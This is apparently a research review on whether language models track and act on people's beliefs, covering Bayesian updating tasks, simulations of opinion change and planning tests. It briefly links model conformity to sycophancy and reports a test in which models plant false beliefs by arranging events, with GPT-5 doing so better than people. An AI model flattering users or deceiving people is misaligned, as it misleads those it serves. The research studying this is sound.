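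The models answer by choosing a letter. Samanta and colleagues take the probability a model gives to each letter as its degree of belief, and repeat each question with the letters reassigned to cancel out any preference for, say, A. They score single numbers by absolute error. To compare two full sets of probabilities, they use the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ|p − q|

Here p is the model's probability for an option and q is the reference probability. The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the model gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2.

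Scoring every estimate in the series can reveal errors that scoring only the last one would miss. In the bag example, the estimates of someone who sees every draw should be 0.70, 0.84 and 0.70. A model that answered 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70 would get the last estimate right, but its average error over the three draws would be about 0.1.

### Results by model size

Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the coin task, most models' estimates moved in the right direction as the flips accumulated. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished the coins better but frequently over-updated, moving towards 0 or 1 while the reference stayed well short of either extreme.

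The wording of the question may account for some of this. The prompt says "Predict the next flip" and allows only a one-letter answer. Someone who correctly believes that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should answer heads every time, because that is the best single guess. A model trained to give the best answer may therefore put nearly all its probability on heads without misjudging the coin. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are not a direct reading of a model's beliefs. Asking for a percentage would help separate the two explanations.

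The format of the evidence also affected accuracy. Qwen 3B had an average error of 0.26 when it received one flip per message, but 0.15 when it received ten at a time. The difference in error between receiving flips one by one and all at once was smaller in larger models.

In the film task, the larger models were better at identifying the user's type but mostly worse at matching the reference for the next rating. The table gives the total variation distance for each, multiplied by 100.

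| Model | User's type | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer hidden facts about a user without reliably using them in predictions. But their comparison with the reference calculation is not quite fair to the models. The calculation uses how often each type of user gives the extra film each star rating. The models are given only each type's average ratings for the other 50 films, so even a model that identified the type perfectly would have to estimate the rating from films with similar labels.

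That handicap applies to every model, so it doesn't explain why the larger ones did worse. They may have put more of their probability on a single rating, as they did with heads or tails. A small model that spreads its probability over several ratings can be closer to the reference even if its inferences about the user are no better.

Some of the medical errors are harder to attribute to the question format, because the models' best guess was itself wrong. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models misjudged between 54% and 95% of urgent cases, often rating them as emergencies. The strongest models gave a probability of about 0.8 to the patient's true reporting style, and stating the inferred style in the prompt improved several models' urgency judgments.

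Taking part in a conversation also affected the models' estimates. When models talked with a simulated patient instead of reading the symptoms, five of the seven assigned a lower probability to the correct level of urgency. In the quarrels, talking with the person who described the dispute made models less inclined to think that person was at fault. The larger models partly corrected this as more evidence came in.

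All seven models date from 2024 and had to answer without reasoning first, so these results may not hold for current reasoning models.

The coin task could test perspective-taking with a small change. An observer, Sally, would leave the room for some of the flips, and the model would estimate the coin's bias, then say what Sally would estimate. The same formula would give both reference answers. A model that over-updates would make both estimates too extreme, while one that loses track of what Sally saw would attribute its own estimate to her.

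## Two opinion studies: predicting how people move after reading others' views

Two studies from 2026 took their reference answers from people's own reports instead of calculating them. Participants gave an answer, read either comments from an online forum or the answers of a few other participants, and then answered again. The studies tested whether language models could reproduce each person's second answer.

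Both groups of researchers were checking a method that social scientists already use, simulating online debate with language models. In a typical simulation, dozens of model-run characters read one another's messages, revise their opinions and write new messages, round after round. Researchers have mostly judged these simulations by whether the overall outcome looks realistic, which doesn't show whether individual characters change their minds the way people do.

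### One simulation per participant

For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 391 people in the UK, matched to the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each person gave opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. They rated a statement on each topic from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and said how familiar the topic was. Half saw a negated version, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income."

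They then read three comments from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. Some participants got two comments in favour and one against, some got the reverse, and some got three fairly neutral ones. Afterwards they rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Each participant did this for three topics, which gave 1,173 belief updates.

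For every update, each of six models received what the participant had seen, the participant's first rating and their familiarity with the topic. The prompt also included a persona, which listed details such as age, education and occupation, and gave scores for the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness. The model had to predict the participant's second rating, rank the comments and write a reason in the participant's voice.

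Because the model is given the first rating, any error in its prediction of the final rating is also an error in the predicted change. If someone moves from 1 to −1 and the model predicts 0, it gets the direction right but only half the distance. The design therefore tests whether the model can predict how a belief changes without requiring it to infer the initial belief.

### A test that ignores errors in opposite directions

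Pohl and colleagues' main score is the mean signed difference between the model's final ratings and the participants':

mean signed difference = [(m₁ − h₁) + (m₂ − h₂) + … + (mₙ − hₙ)] / n

Here m is the model's rating and h is the rating of the person it simulated. Pohl and colleagues used a permutation test to judge whether the mean difference was further from zero than chance would explain. If the model's ratings were interchangeable with the human ones, swapping the two within a pair would not matter. A swap only reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so a program can flip the signs at random and recalculate the mean many times. The p-value is the share of these random means at least as far from zero as the real one. Because they tested six models, they required a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, to call a difference significant.

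| Model | Mean signed difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.055 | 0.082 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.021 | 0.520 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.011 | 0.752 |

Only Llama differed significantly from the participants. Pohl and colleagues describe the updates of the last four models in the table as faithful to the human data, but this test cannot establish that.

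If a model's errors for four people are +2, −2, +1 and −1, its mean signed difference is zero, even though its predictions are off by 1.5 points on average. Something similar happened with GPT-5-Mini. Its mean signed difference of 0.011 was the smallest of the six, but its mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.82, which is large for a five-point scale. It overestimated some people's ratings and underestimated others' by almost the same total amount.

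The MAEs ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5-Mini's MAE was much closer to Llama's than to Gemini's, and Llama was the only model that failed the permutation test.

A program that randomly shuffled the participants' final ratings among them would pass the permutation test, because its mean signed difference would be exactly zero, even though it used no information about which person holds which view. Larger errors also make the test easier to pass, because flipping the signs of larger differences spreads the means more widely. With 1,173 pairs, a model that is always one point off fails if its mean signed difference exceeds about 0.08. If it is always two points off, the limit rises to about 0.15.

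Pohl and colleagues also ran a chi-squared test, which compares how many final ratings fell on each of the five positions. All six models differed significantly from the participants, including the four that had looked faithful. The test can detect a lack of strong opinions that the mean can hide. But like the mean, it doesn't account for who gave which answer, so the program that deals out ratings at random would also pass.

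### Comparing the models with no change at all

Whether an MAE of 0.64 is good depends on the MAE of the no-change baseline, which predicts that each participant will repeat their first rating. The baseline's MAE therefore equals the average size of the participants' changes, ignoring direction. Pohl and colleagues plot this average but don't state the number or compare the models' errors with it. They do report that it was slightly smaller than the average change the models predicted, and that the size of people's changes had a standard deviation of 0.87. These two facts only slightly narrow the range of possible values for the baseline's MAE, as two invented sets of participants show.

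| Size of change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average (baseline MAE) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 65% | 22% | 8% | 4% | 1% | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Second set | 48% | 36% | 11% | 4% | 1% | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Both sets have about the right standard deviation. In the first set, the baseline would beat all six models. In the second, Gemini would beat the baseline, but GPT-5-Mini and Llama would still do worse than it.

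If the average change is a and the standard deviation is s, the share of ratings that changed is at least a²/(a² + s²). GPT-5-Mini beats the baseline only if a exceeds 0.82, which would mean that at least 47% of ratings changed. For Gemini, the minimum is 35%.

Other experiments suggest that this is a demanding condition. In *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, Proma, Baten and colleagues (2024) had 163 people rate statements about spending on climate change, then showed them how others had answered. Participants changed their rating only 25% of the time, even though the scale had seven positions. Comments chosen from a forum devoted to changing minds may be more persuasive. Still, GPT-5-Mini and Llama probably did worse than a predictor without access to the comments, and it is unclear whether Gemini did better.

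### Many small changes

The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by less. The size of the changes varied significantly less for all six models than for people, who tended either to keep their opinion or to change it by a fair amount.

This tendency hurts a model's score when the metric is MAE. Suppose four people in ten move by two points and the other six stay put. The no-change baseline has an MAE of 0.8. A model that predicts a one-point move for everyone, in the right direction for the four who do move, is off by one point for all ten people, so its MAE is 1, which is worse than the baseline.

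Pohl and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions may tend to take an action because the prompt mentions it, though they did not test this. A prompt that asks for an "updated" opinion might produce an update for that reason alone. An easy check would be to reword the request so that keeping the first rating is the normal response.

The models also predicted neutral ratings too often and strong agreement or disagreement too rarely, with partial exceptions for Gemini and GPT-5-Mini. They were given people's real first ratings, so the error must lie in how they predicted people would move, with too many shifting towards the middle or too few staying at the extremes.

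### Which comments people find convincing

A model might predict the right change for the wrong reason, so Pohl and colleagues compared the comment rankings too. They used Kendall's rank correlation. Three comments form three pairs, and the score depends on how many of them the model and the person put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 3

If a participant ranks the comments A, B, C and the model ranks them B, A, C, they agree on the order of two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 1/3. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random ones average 0. The six models' averages ranged from −0.036 for Llama to 0.020 for Claude, practically no better than random guessing.

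People also disagreed with one another. One participant's favourite comment was often another's last choice, so the average rank of most comments was near the middle. The models ranked the same comments high or low for nearly everyone they simulated. They seem to have judged which argument was better in general, but the task was to judge which would appeal to a particular person.

It is hard to know how well a good predictor could have done. If people's preferences among these comments are mostly unpredictable from their first rating and personality, even the best possible predictor with that information would score close to zero. The average τ between two participants who read the same comments and held the same initial view would be a useful reference, but it is missing. The ratings also have no test-retest ceiling, because nobody answered the same question again without reading anything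 new.

### Taking away the persona

Simulations usually give each character a persona on the assumption that a person's background helps predict their behaviour. Pohl and colleagues reran three models with parts of the persona removed, but always kept the first rating and familiarity with the topic. The table shows the mean signed differences.

| Information in the prompt | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5-Mini |
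|---|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.011 |
| No demographic details | 0.083 | 0.112 | −0.003 |
| No personality scores | 0.060 | 0.117 | 0.055 |
| Neither | 0.073 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Removing information about the participants had no consistent effect. Qwen3-32B became significantly different from the participants when the demographic details were removed, but not when the personality scores were removed as well. GPT-5-Mini was slightly closer to zero with neither kind of information than with both.

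The mean signed difference is a poor score for this question, though. Suppose a model is given people's ages and correctly lowers its predictions for older participants and raises them for younger ones by the same total amount. Its individual predictions improve, but the mean signed difference does not change. Comparing the MAE with and without the persona would be more informative.

The participants' own data better support Pohl and colleagues' conclusion. In a regression on the size and direction of people's changes, the first rating, the topic, familiarity with it, and working part-time instead of full-time stood out. The first rating matters partly for a trivial reason, since someone already at 2 can only stay or move down. The employment result could easily be chance, given how many factors were in the regression. If background hardly predicts how people's ratings change, giving a model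 that information helps little and may mislead it. Some models responded to details that had no visible effect on people's changes. For instance, agreeableness affected Claude's and Qwen3-32B's predictions, and ethnicity affected GPT-5.2's.

A person's background may be more useful for predicting what they believe than for predicting how their beliefs change. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) used data from Debate.org and found that a person's demographic details and their stances on other topics each helped models predict their stance on a given topic.

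### Guessing the starting point

Pohl and colleagues next withheld the first rating, so the models had to guess it from the persona and familiarity with the topic. For all six models, the distribution of guesses differed significantly from that of the participants' first ratings, again with too few strong opinions. When the models then updated their guesses, all six also failed the permutation test on the final ratings, with p-values below 0.0001.

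The second failure largely follows from the first. If a person moves from 2 to 1 and a model predicts a move from 0 to −1, the model gets the change exactly right, but its final rating is two points off. The result shows how much the models depend on an accurate starting point. Comparing the predicted changes with the real ones would show whether their updates also get worse.

The distinction matters for what Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. In a debate simulation with several rounds, each round starts with the opinions from the end of the last. Small errors in each update carry forward, until the characters' mix of opinions no longer resembles that of a human population. Pohl and colleagues argue that the models' updates then become less and less reliable. Many simulations start with random opinions, so they may be unrealistic from the first round.

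The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, because nothing in a closed simulation corrects the errors. But Pohl and colleagues tested only one update, so they did not observe drift over several rounds or measure its speed. Errors might build up quickly if they stay in the same direction, or partly cancel if they don't. The models' preference for neutral answers suggests that opinions would gradually move toward the middle. Some earlier simulations instead became more polarised than expected, which Pohl and colleagues acknowledge but cannot explain.

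Using a stronger general-purpose model may not solve the problem. GPT-5.2 had a larger mean signed difference than the smaller GPT-5-Mini, and the much smaller Qwen3-32B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The score's weaknesses also affect this comparison, but the ranking by MAE doesn't follow capability either, since a fast, inexpensive Gemini model came first. Pohl and colleagues also tested versions of the open model OLMo 3 saved at different points in its later training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and human preferences. They found no steady improvement or decline.

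### Opinions in a small network

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on an experiment in which participants saw one another's answers. The human data came from *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), which ran the experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election.

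Each round began with a factual claim about a political topic, such as the false claim that electric and hybrid vehicles make up 30% of all cars on American roads. Participants rated how much they believed it from 0 to 4 and wrote a reason. They then saw the ratings and reasons of three others and rated the claim again. At the end of the round, they chose three people to follow, whose answers they would be more likely to see next time.

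The models simulated 341 of these participants on claims about immigration and about fuel and oil, with three rounds each, for a total of 1,023 cases. The persona again consisted of demographic details and Big Five scores. Unlike in Pohl and colleagues' main experiment, the model never received the participant's first rating. It generated its own, received the answers that the real participant had seen, and then updated that rating.

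The models' first ratings were already far from the participants'. Proma and colleagues measured the gap between two sets of ratings with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. Two random halves of the human sample were 0.06 points apart, while the models were between 0.28 and 1.40 points away from the participants. The models also predicted individual participants' first ratings poorly, with the highest correlation, 0.31, coming from Llama 3.3 70B.

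### Models that answer with the facts

On average, all six reasoning models gave lower first ratings than people did, while most of the ordinary models gave higher ones. The reasoning models' most common answer was 0, meaning complete disbelief.

Proma and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Two-thirds of the claims were false, and reasoning models may be better at spotting that. They may therefore have rated the claims by whether they were true, instead of by what the participant believed. This is the same mistake as expecting Sally to look in the box because the marble is there. A person who has never looked up the figures might well believe that 30% of American cars are electric or hybrid.

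Scoring true and false claims separately could test this. A model that substitutes its own knowledge should overestimate people's belief in true claims and underestimate their belief in false ones. A model that is merely sceptical should underestimate belief in both.

These results only partly match the neutral bias that Pohl and colleagues found. Most of the ordinary models favoured the midpoint, but the reasoning models used the ends of the scale more than people did. The type of question may explain the difference. The question of whether penalty shootouts are a good way to decide a match has no correct answer that a model could rely on, whereas a claim about the share of electric cars is either true or false.

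### Measuring social influence

To see how people and models respond to others, Proma and colleagues calculated two numbers for each case:

gap = average first rating of the people shown − own first rating

change = own second rating − own first rating

Someone who rates a claim 4 and sees ratings of 1, 2 and 3 has a gap of −2. If they then lower their rating to 3, their change is −1. The social influence measure is the Spearman rank correlation between gap and change across all cases. It is high if people whose ratings are furthest above the ones they see lower their own the most, and people whose ratings are furthest below raise their own the most.

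The participants' social influence was about 0.32, and their average first rating was about 2.25. The table gives the models' figures.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average first rating | Social influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 3.10 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 2.97 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 2.39 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 2.21 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 2.06 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 2.57 | 0.44 |
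| Qwen3 1.7B | Yes | 1.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | Yes | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 1.88 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Yes | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss 120B | Yes | 1.20 | 0.38 |

Eleven of the 12 models scored higher than people, eight of them significantly. Proma and colleagues conclude that models are more conformist than people. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to.

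The models may well be conformist, but the measure has two weaknesses as evidence for it. The first is that it partly reflects how often someone changes their answer. In the 2024 climate experiment, a very similar measure was between 0.31 and 0.34 for all participants, but about 0.62 for only the cases in which people changed their rating. When people did change their rating, then, they moved towards the others fairly reliably. The models changed their ratings more often than people did, so part of their higher score may come from having fewer unchanged ratings.

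The measure can also be high without any influence, because subtracting the first rating in both the gap and the change is enough to create a correlation. Suppose a model picks both of its ratings at random, regardless of other people's views. If its first rating happens to be 4, the other people's ratings will usually be lower, and so will its second rating. If all the ratings are independent and equally spread out, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between gap and change is 1/√(8/3), or about 0.61, which is higher than the figure for any model in the table.

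Some of the apparent conformity could be inconsistency, because Proma and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.2, which makes answers more varied. The answers were not purely random, since the prompt reminded the models of their first rating and reason. To settle how much was influence, the researchers could add a control condition in which the model rates the claim a second time without seeing any other answers, then calculate the same correlation using the answers withheld from it. Only the amount above that level would count as influence.

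The design of the original experiment also complicates the human figure. About half the participants saw answers from two people and a chatbot, which always gave the correct rating and cited news reports to support it. Participants in that group moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. Proma and colleagues don't say which group their 341 participants came from. The measure gives a well-sourced argument from the chatbot the same weight as a stranger's hunch, although people probably weighed them differently.

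### Predicting individual changes

Proma and colleagues also correlated each model's changes with those of the participants it simulated, and described the correlations as weak for all 12 models. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they start from their own guesses. For example, a participant might begin at 4, see an average of 2 and move down to 3, while the model begins at 0, sees the same answers and moves up to 1. Both moved one point towards the average, but their changes have opposite signs, which counts against the model.

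A low correlation therefore doesn't show that the models misjudge how people respond to others. Giving each model the participant's real first rating, as Pohl and colleagues did, would separate the two problems.

The models seemed to do better at choosing whom to follow. The average rating of the people a model followed correlated strongly with the average for the people the participant followed. Much of this correlation comes from the format, because if two people each pick three names at random from the same list of six, the average ratings of their picks will have a correlation of about 0.5. Participants preferred people who agreed with them, and most models showed this preference less strongly. The ratings of the people participants followed were on average 0.95 points from the participants' own first ratings. For seven of the nine models that could complete this stage, the distance was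 larger, up to 1.60 for Llama 3.2 3B.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that models change their answers more readily than people do. This is probably the most secure result. It holds for opinions and factual claims, for commercial and open models, and whether the initial belief is the person's own or a guess. Both studies also found that demographic details and personality scores are not enough to infer someone's initial belief. Neither found that larger models were reliably better. In the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model was further from people's first ratings than the 1.7-billion one, and the 8- and 32-billion models were almost equally far away.

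The two studies handle simulation drift differently. Proma and colleagues started every round fresh, partly so that a mistake in one round would not affect the next. That makes the comparison with people cleaner, but in a real debate simulation mistakes can carry over from round to round.

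## Tests of whether models act on the beliefs they infer

In question-answering tests such as BigToM and FANToM, a model says what a character believes, knows or will do, but never has to act on its answer. An assistant has to act on what it infers about a user's beliefs, for example by telling the user about a change they missed. Several recent tests therefore check whether models use the beliefs they infer when they predict behaviour, make plans or direct other people.

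### Why a correct answer can go unused

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. When asked to predict that move, Llama 2 70B was right 96.8% of the time, yet it played hardly better than someone choosing at random. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play earns 1 point per round less than perfect play. Llama 2 earned 0.97 points per round less than perfect play, but would have earned only 0.05 less if it had countered its own predictions.

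The predictions and the moves came from separate prompts, so the prompt for a move did not include the model's correct prediction. Riemer and colleagues call predicting others "literal" theory of mind and adapting to them "functional" theory of mind. They argue that researchers can assume the two are linked when testing people, but not when testing language models.

A model that is asked about a belief can tell from the question that the belief matters. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) leaves this hint out of some of its questions about 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the chips inside are mouldy. GPT-5 correctly answered whether the character was aware of the hidden fact in 98.5% of the stories. It correctly predicted the character's next action, such as paying or reporting the mould, in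 only 64.4%. When asked whether that action was reasonable, it scored 40.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The 98.5% score probably overstates the model's ability, since the main character is unaware in every story. A model that always answered "no" would get full marks, because the test lacks the true-belief versions that BigToM includes.

Better evidence comes from reminding a model of its own answer. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer about a character's awareness into the prompt, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a rise from 28.9% to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models could already infer the belief but had not used it in their predictions.

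Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less, because a model can reason at length without considering what the character knows. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that her neighbour would keep a safe distance, although the neighbour could see only the toolbox.

### Separating evidence, beliefs and decisions

In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), models read about people who have different information, then answer questions or plan for them. The tasks come from C-WAH, a household simulation in which Alice and Bob move objects around, and CalBench, a test of scheduling meetings.

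Yin and colleagues score five tests separately. In an example from their prompts, Bob takes a book from a shelf and carries it into the study, where Alice sees him holding it. After Alice leaves, Bob puts the book on a bench. The table shows how each test applies to this story.

| Test | What the model has to do | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| World | Say where the book is | On the bench |
| Access | List where Alice has seen it or heard that it was | On the shelf, in Bob's hands |
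| Belief | Say where Alice thinks it is now | In Bob's hands |
| Decision | Say where Alice would go to get it | To Bob |
| Execution | Direct Alice and Bob until every object is in its place | All goals met |

Each request is independent, so a wrong answer about access doesn't affect the question about belief. Two kinds of control help locate the errors. One gives the model the evidence each person has received and asks what that person believes as a result. The other gives it the correct beliefs and asks for a decision or plan. If a model does better when given the correct beliefs, inferring them was part of its problem. Any errors that remain come from how it uses them.

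Yin and colleagues tested six models. They ran the open models Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B with thinking switched off, and Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-6.1 Sol with medium reasoning effort.

### Right beliefs, wrong schedules

In the scheduling tasks, five people have to fit five meetings into 16 time slots. Some existing commitments can move for a penalty, and others can't move. Everyone announces their calendar, and then two people learn that one of their movable commitments is now fixed. They tell either the whole group or a single colleague. For each person, the model has to find the schedule with the lowest penalty given what that person knows.

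A smaller example shows why the answers can differ. A, B and C want the earliest time when all three are free, and they start by believing that 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00 all work. B then becomes unavailable at 14:00 and C at 15:00, and each tells only A. A should now propose 16:00, B 15:00 and C 14:00, although only 16:00 works for all three.

The models were compared on 91 stories, with five people each, for which every model gave complete answers. A person's beliefs counted as recovered only if all 80 calendar entries were correct. Claude recovered the beliefs of all 455 people but found the best schedule from the person's viewpoint for only 309 of them (67.9%). Qwen3.5-27B recovered the beliefs of slightly fewer people (440) but found the best schedule for far more (400). Qwen3.5-9B recovered the beliefs of only 66 people but found the best schedule for 227, which is possible because a schedule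 doesn't depend on every entry.

Many of Claude's errors probably came from failing to find the best schedule rather than from failing to use people's beliefs. Yin and colleagues calculated the best schedule for the real calendars and found that it was also the best schedule given the person's beliefs in 466 of 485 cases. A perfect scheduler that used the real calendars and ignored people's beliefs would therefore have scored 96%, so replacing beliefs with the truth can't explain most of Claude's errors. Claude may have ignored some updates or made mistakes in comparing schedules.

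The supplied-belief control suggests that Claude had trouble both using the beliefs and comparing costs. Across 67 stories, Claude found the best schedule in 232 of 335 cases from the story alone, 259 with the correct beliefs in words, and 283 with the beliefs in symbolic form. Claude rarely got these beliefs wrong when asked about them directly, so the gain suggests that it had not been using them fully. Some of the gain may have come from a ready-made calendar being easier to work from than a story. Claude still got 52 schedules wrong with the symbolic calendars.

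Only 19 of the 485 cases strictly required the model to plan from a person's mistaken view, and these came from six tasks. Gemini got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each, and the two smaller Qwen models got none. These cases measure the use of beliefs much more directly than the overall score does, but six tasks are too few to rank the models reliably.

In one story, Qwen3.5-27B's schedules contradicted its answers about what people knew. B's commitment in slot 8 becomes fixed, and B tells only D. The model wrongly answered that A, C and E also knew, yet its schedules for these three put a meeting in slot 8, which fits their outdated information. It gave B the same schedule, despite having answered that B knew the slot was blocked. The model may have worked out one schedule and copied it for all four people. If so, the three correct schedules involved little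 reasoning about beliefs.

### Directing people around a house

In the household tasks, a model can have someone fetch an object only from where that person believes it is. It can also pass on information or send people to explore. Beliefs therefore matter much more than they do in scheduling. A simple program that used people's beliefs completed 42 of 43 tasks, while one that used the objects' true locations completed 13.

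The models' belief scores in the table come from 2,852 entries at 218 moments in the 43 tasks. The counts of completed tasks are out of the 40 for which every model had valid runs both with and without supplied beliefs.

| Model | Beliefs correct | Beliefs correct, given the evidence | Tasks completed | Tasks completed, given the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 60.2% | 5 | 8 |
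| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3% | 69.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 91.4% | 22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 92.3% | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 99.9% | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 99.6% | 38 | 40 |

Qwen3.5-4B had more trouble tracking what evidence each person had than understanding the scene. It got 93.1% of the object locations right but only 33.8% of the entries about evidence. Outdated beliefs were especially hard for it, and it got only 22 of 247 right, compared with 158 for Claude and 233 for Gemini.

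Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 55.0% to 75.0% of tasks when it was given the beliefs, so mistakes about beliefs probably caused some of its failures. But each model attempted each task only once, so the gain of eight tasks could be partly luck.

Qwen3.5-4B answered all 218 decision questions correctly when it had the beliefs, but completed only 20.0% of the tasks. With the beliefs in the prompt, a decision question only requires finding the right entry, whereas completing a task takes up to 20 rounds of decisions about whom to send where. Qwen3.5-9B answered 216 of the questions correctly, but in 35 of its 40 attempts with supplied beliefs it never assigned anyone to fetch anything and mostly kept sending people to explore. Both models seem to have lacked the ability to run the task, even when given Alice's and Bob's beliefs.

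Claude showed the opposite pattern, completing 38 tasks despite getting more than a quarter of the belief entries wrong. Many of those entries didn't matter for the next move, and a coordinator in this simulation can also correct someone's belief by sending a message.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker contrast between answering questions about partners' knowledge and acting on it, using household tasks in which several model-run agents have private information and can send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models succeeded in all three attempts at any task, though on average they correctly answered 45.0% of questions about what their partners knew. In one failure, an agent knew which cabinet was the target but told its partners only after they had put the object in the wrong one.

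However, the hard tasks were largely developed from ones that current models had already failed, which partly explains the low completion rates. The gap can reverse on the standard tasks, where Gemini Pro completed 39.2% on a single attempt but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly.

### Bringing about a belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reverse the Sally–Anne test in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. In their test, NCP-ExploreToM, the model has to give a character a target belief by arranging events, and it can't persuade anyone by talking.

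For instance, Olivia has to believe that the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is really in reception. One solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. She has to leave first because she would otherwise notice the laptop moving.

The model can take six actions, which move people between rooms, move objects between rooms or containers, or change an object's state, such as a laptop's charge. The characters always comply and do nothing else. The program that tracks their beliefs comes from *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), which generates stories and updates each character's beliefs after every event.

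The 600 tasks set each of 120 goals in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. A goal combines up to three target beliefs, some of them second-order, with facts about where things really are. The model succeeds only if every part of the goal holds at the end. Each task also has a question version, in which the model reads a story that achieves the same goal and must correctly answer a question about each part.

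The table gives success rates in percent for 440 tasks with at least one false belief and 160 with only true beliefs. Forty people did 15 tasks each, so each task had one human attempt.

| | False-belief tasks | Question version of those tasks | True-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.5 |
| People | 54.8 | not tested | 89.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 80.7 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 80.9 | 76.9 |
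| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2 | 10.0 | 88.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 | 7.3 | 85.6 |

GPT-5 did much better than people on false beliefs and about as well on true ones. The participants had passed two practice tasks and used a click-and-drag display, because people had done unexpectedly badly with text alone in a pilot. They were not experts, so the human score is a modest standard.

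The true-belief tasks seem to require little theory of mind. The two Haiku models almost never produced a false belief but did about as well as GPT-5 and people on true ones. A model can probably meet many of these goals by moving everything to the places named in the goal, without considering who is watching.

Deceiving someone is harder for models than informing them, which Slater and colleagues see as a good sign for safety. For GPT-5, though, the difference was only eight points, far smaller than for people.

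The paper also describes GPT-5 as less consistent than people across the five settings. Its success rates on false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about four points. With 88 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce about that much variation.

### Comparing the two designs

Yin and colleagues can test whether a model infers beliefs separately from whether it uses them, because the relevant beliefs exist before the model acts. In NCP-ExploreToM, the model is given the target belief at the start, but it must predict how each action will change what the characters believe. Telling the model in advance what the characters believe wouldn't remove the need for inference, because its actions keep changing those beliefs.

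In 172 of the 440 false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the question version but failed to bring about the goal. In only 26 did it bring about the goal but fail the question version. This is consistent with a gap between inferring beliefs and using them, but planning is again part of the difficulty. The model can answer the questions one at a time, while its actions have to satisfy every part of the goal together, and its success rate fell as the goals got larger.

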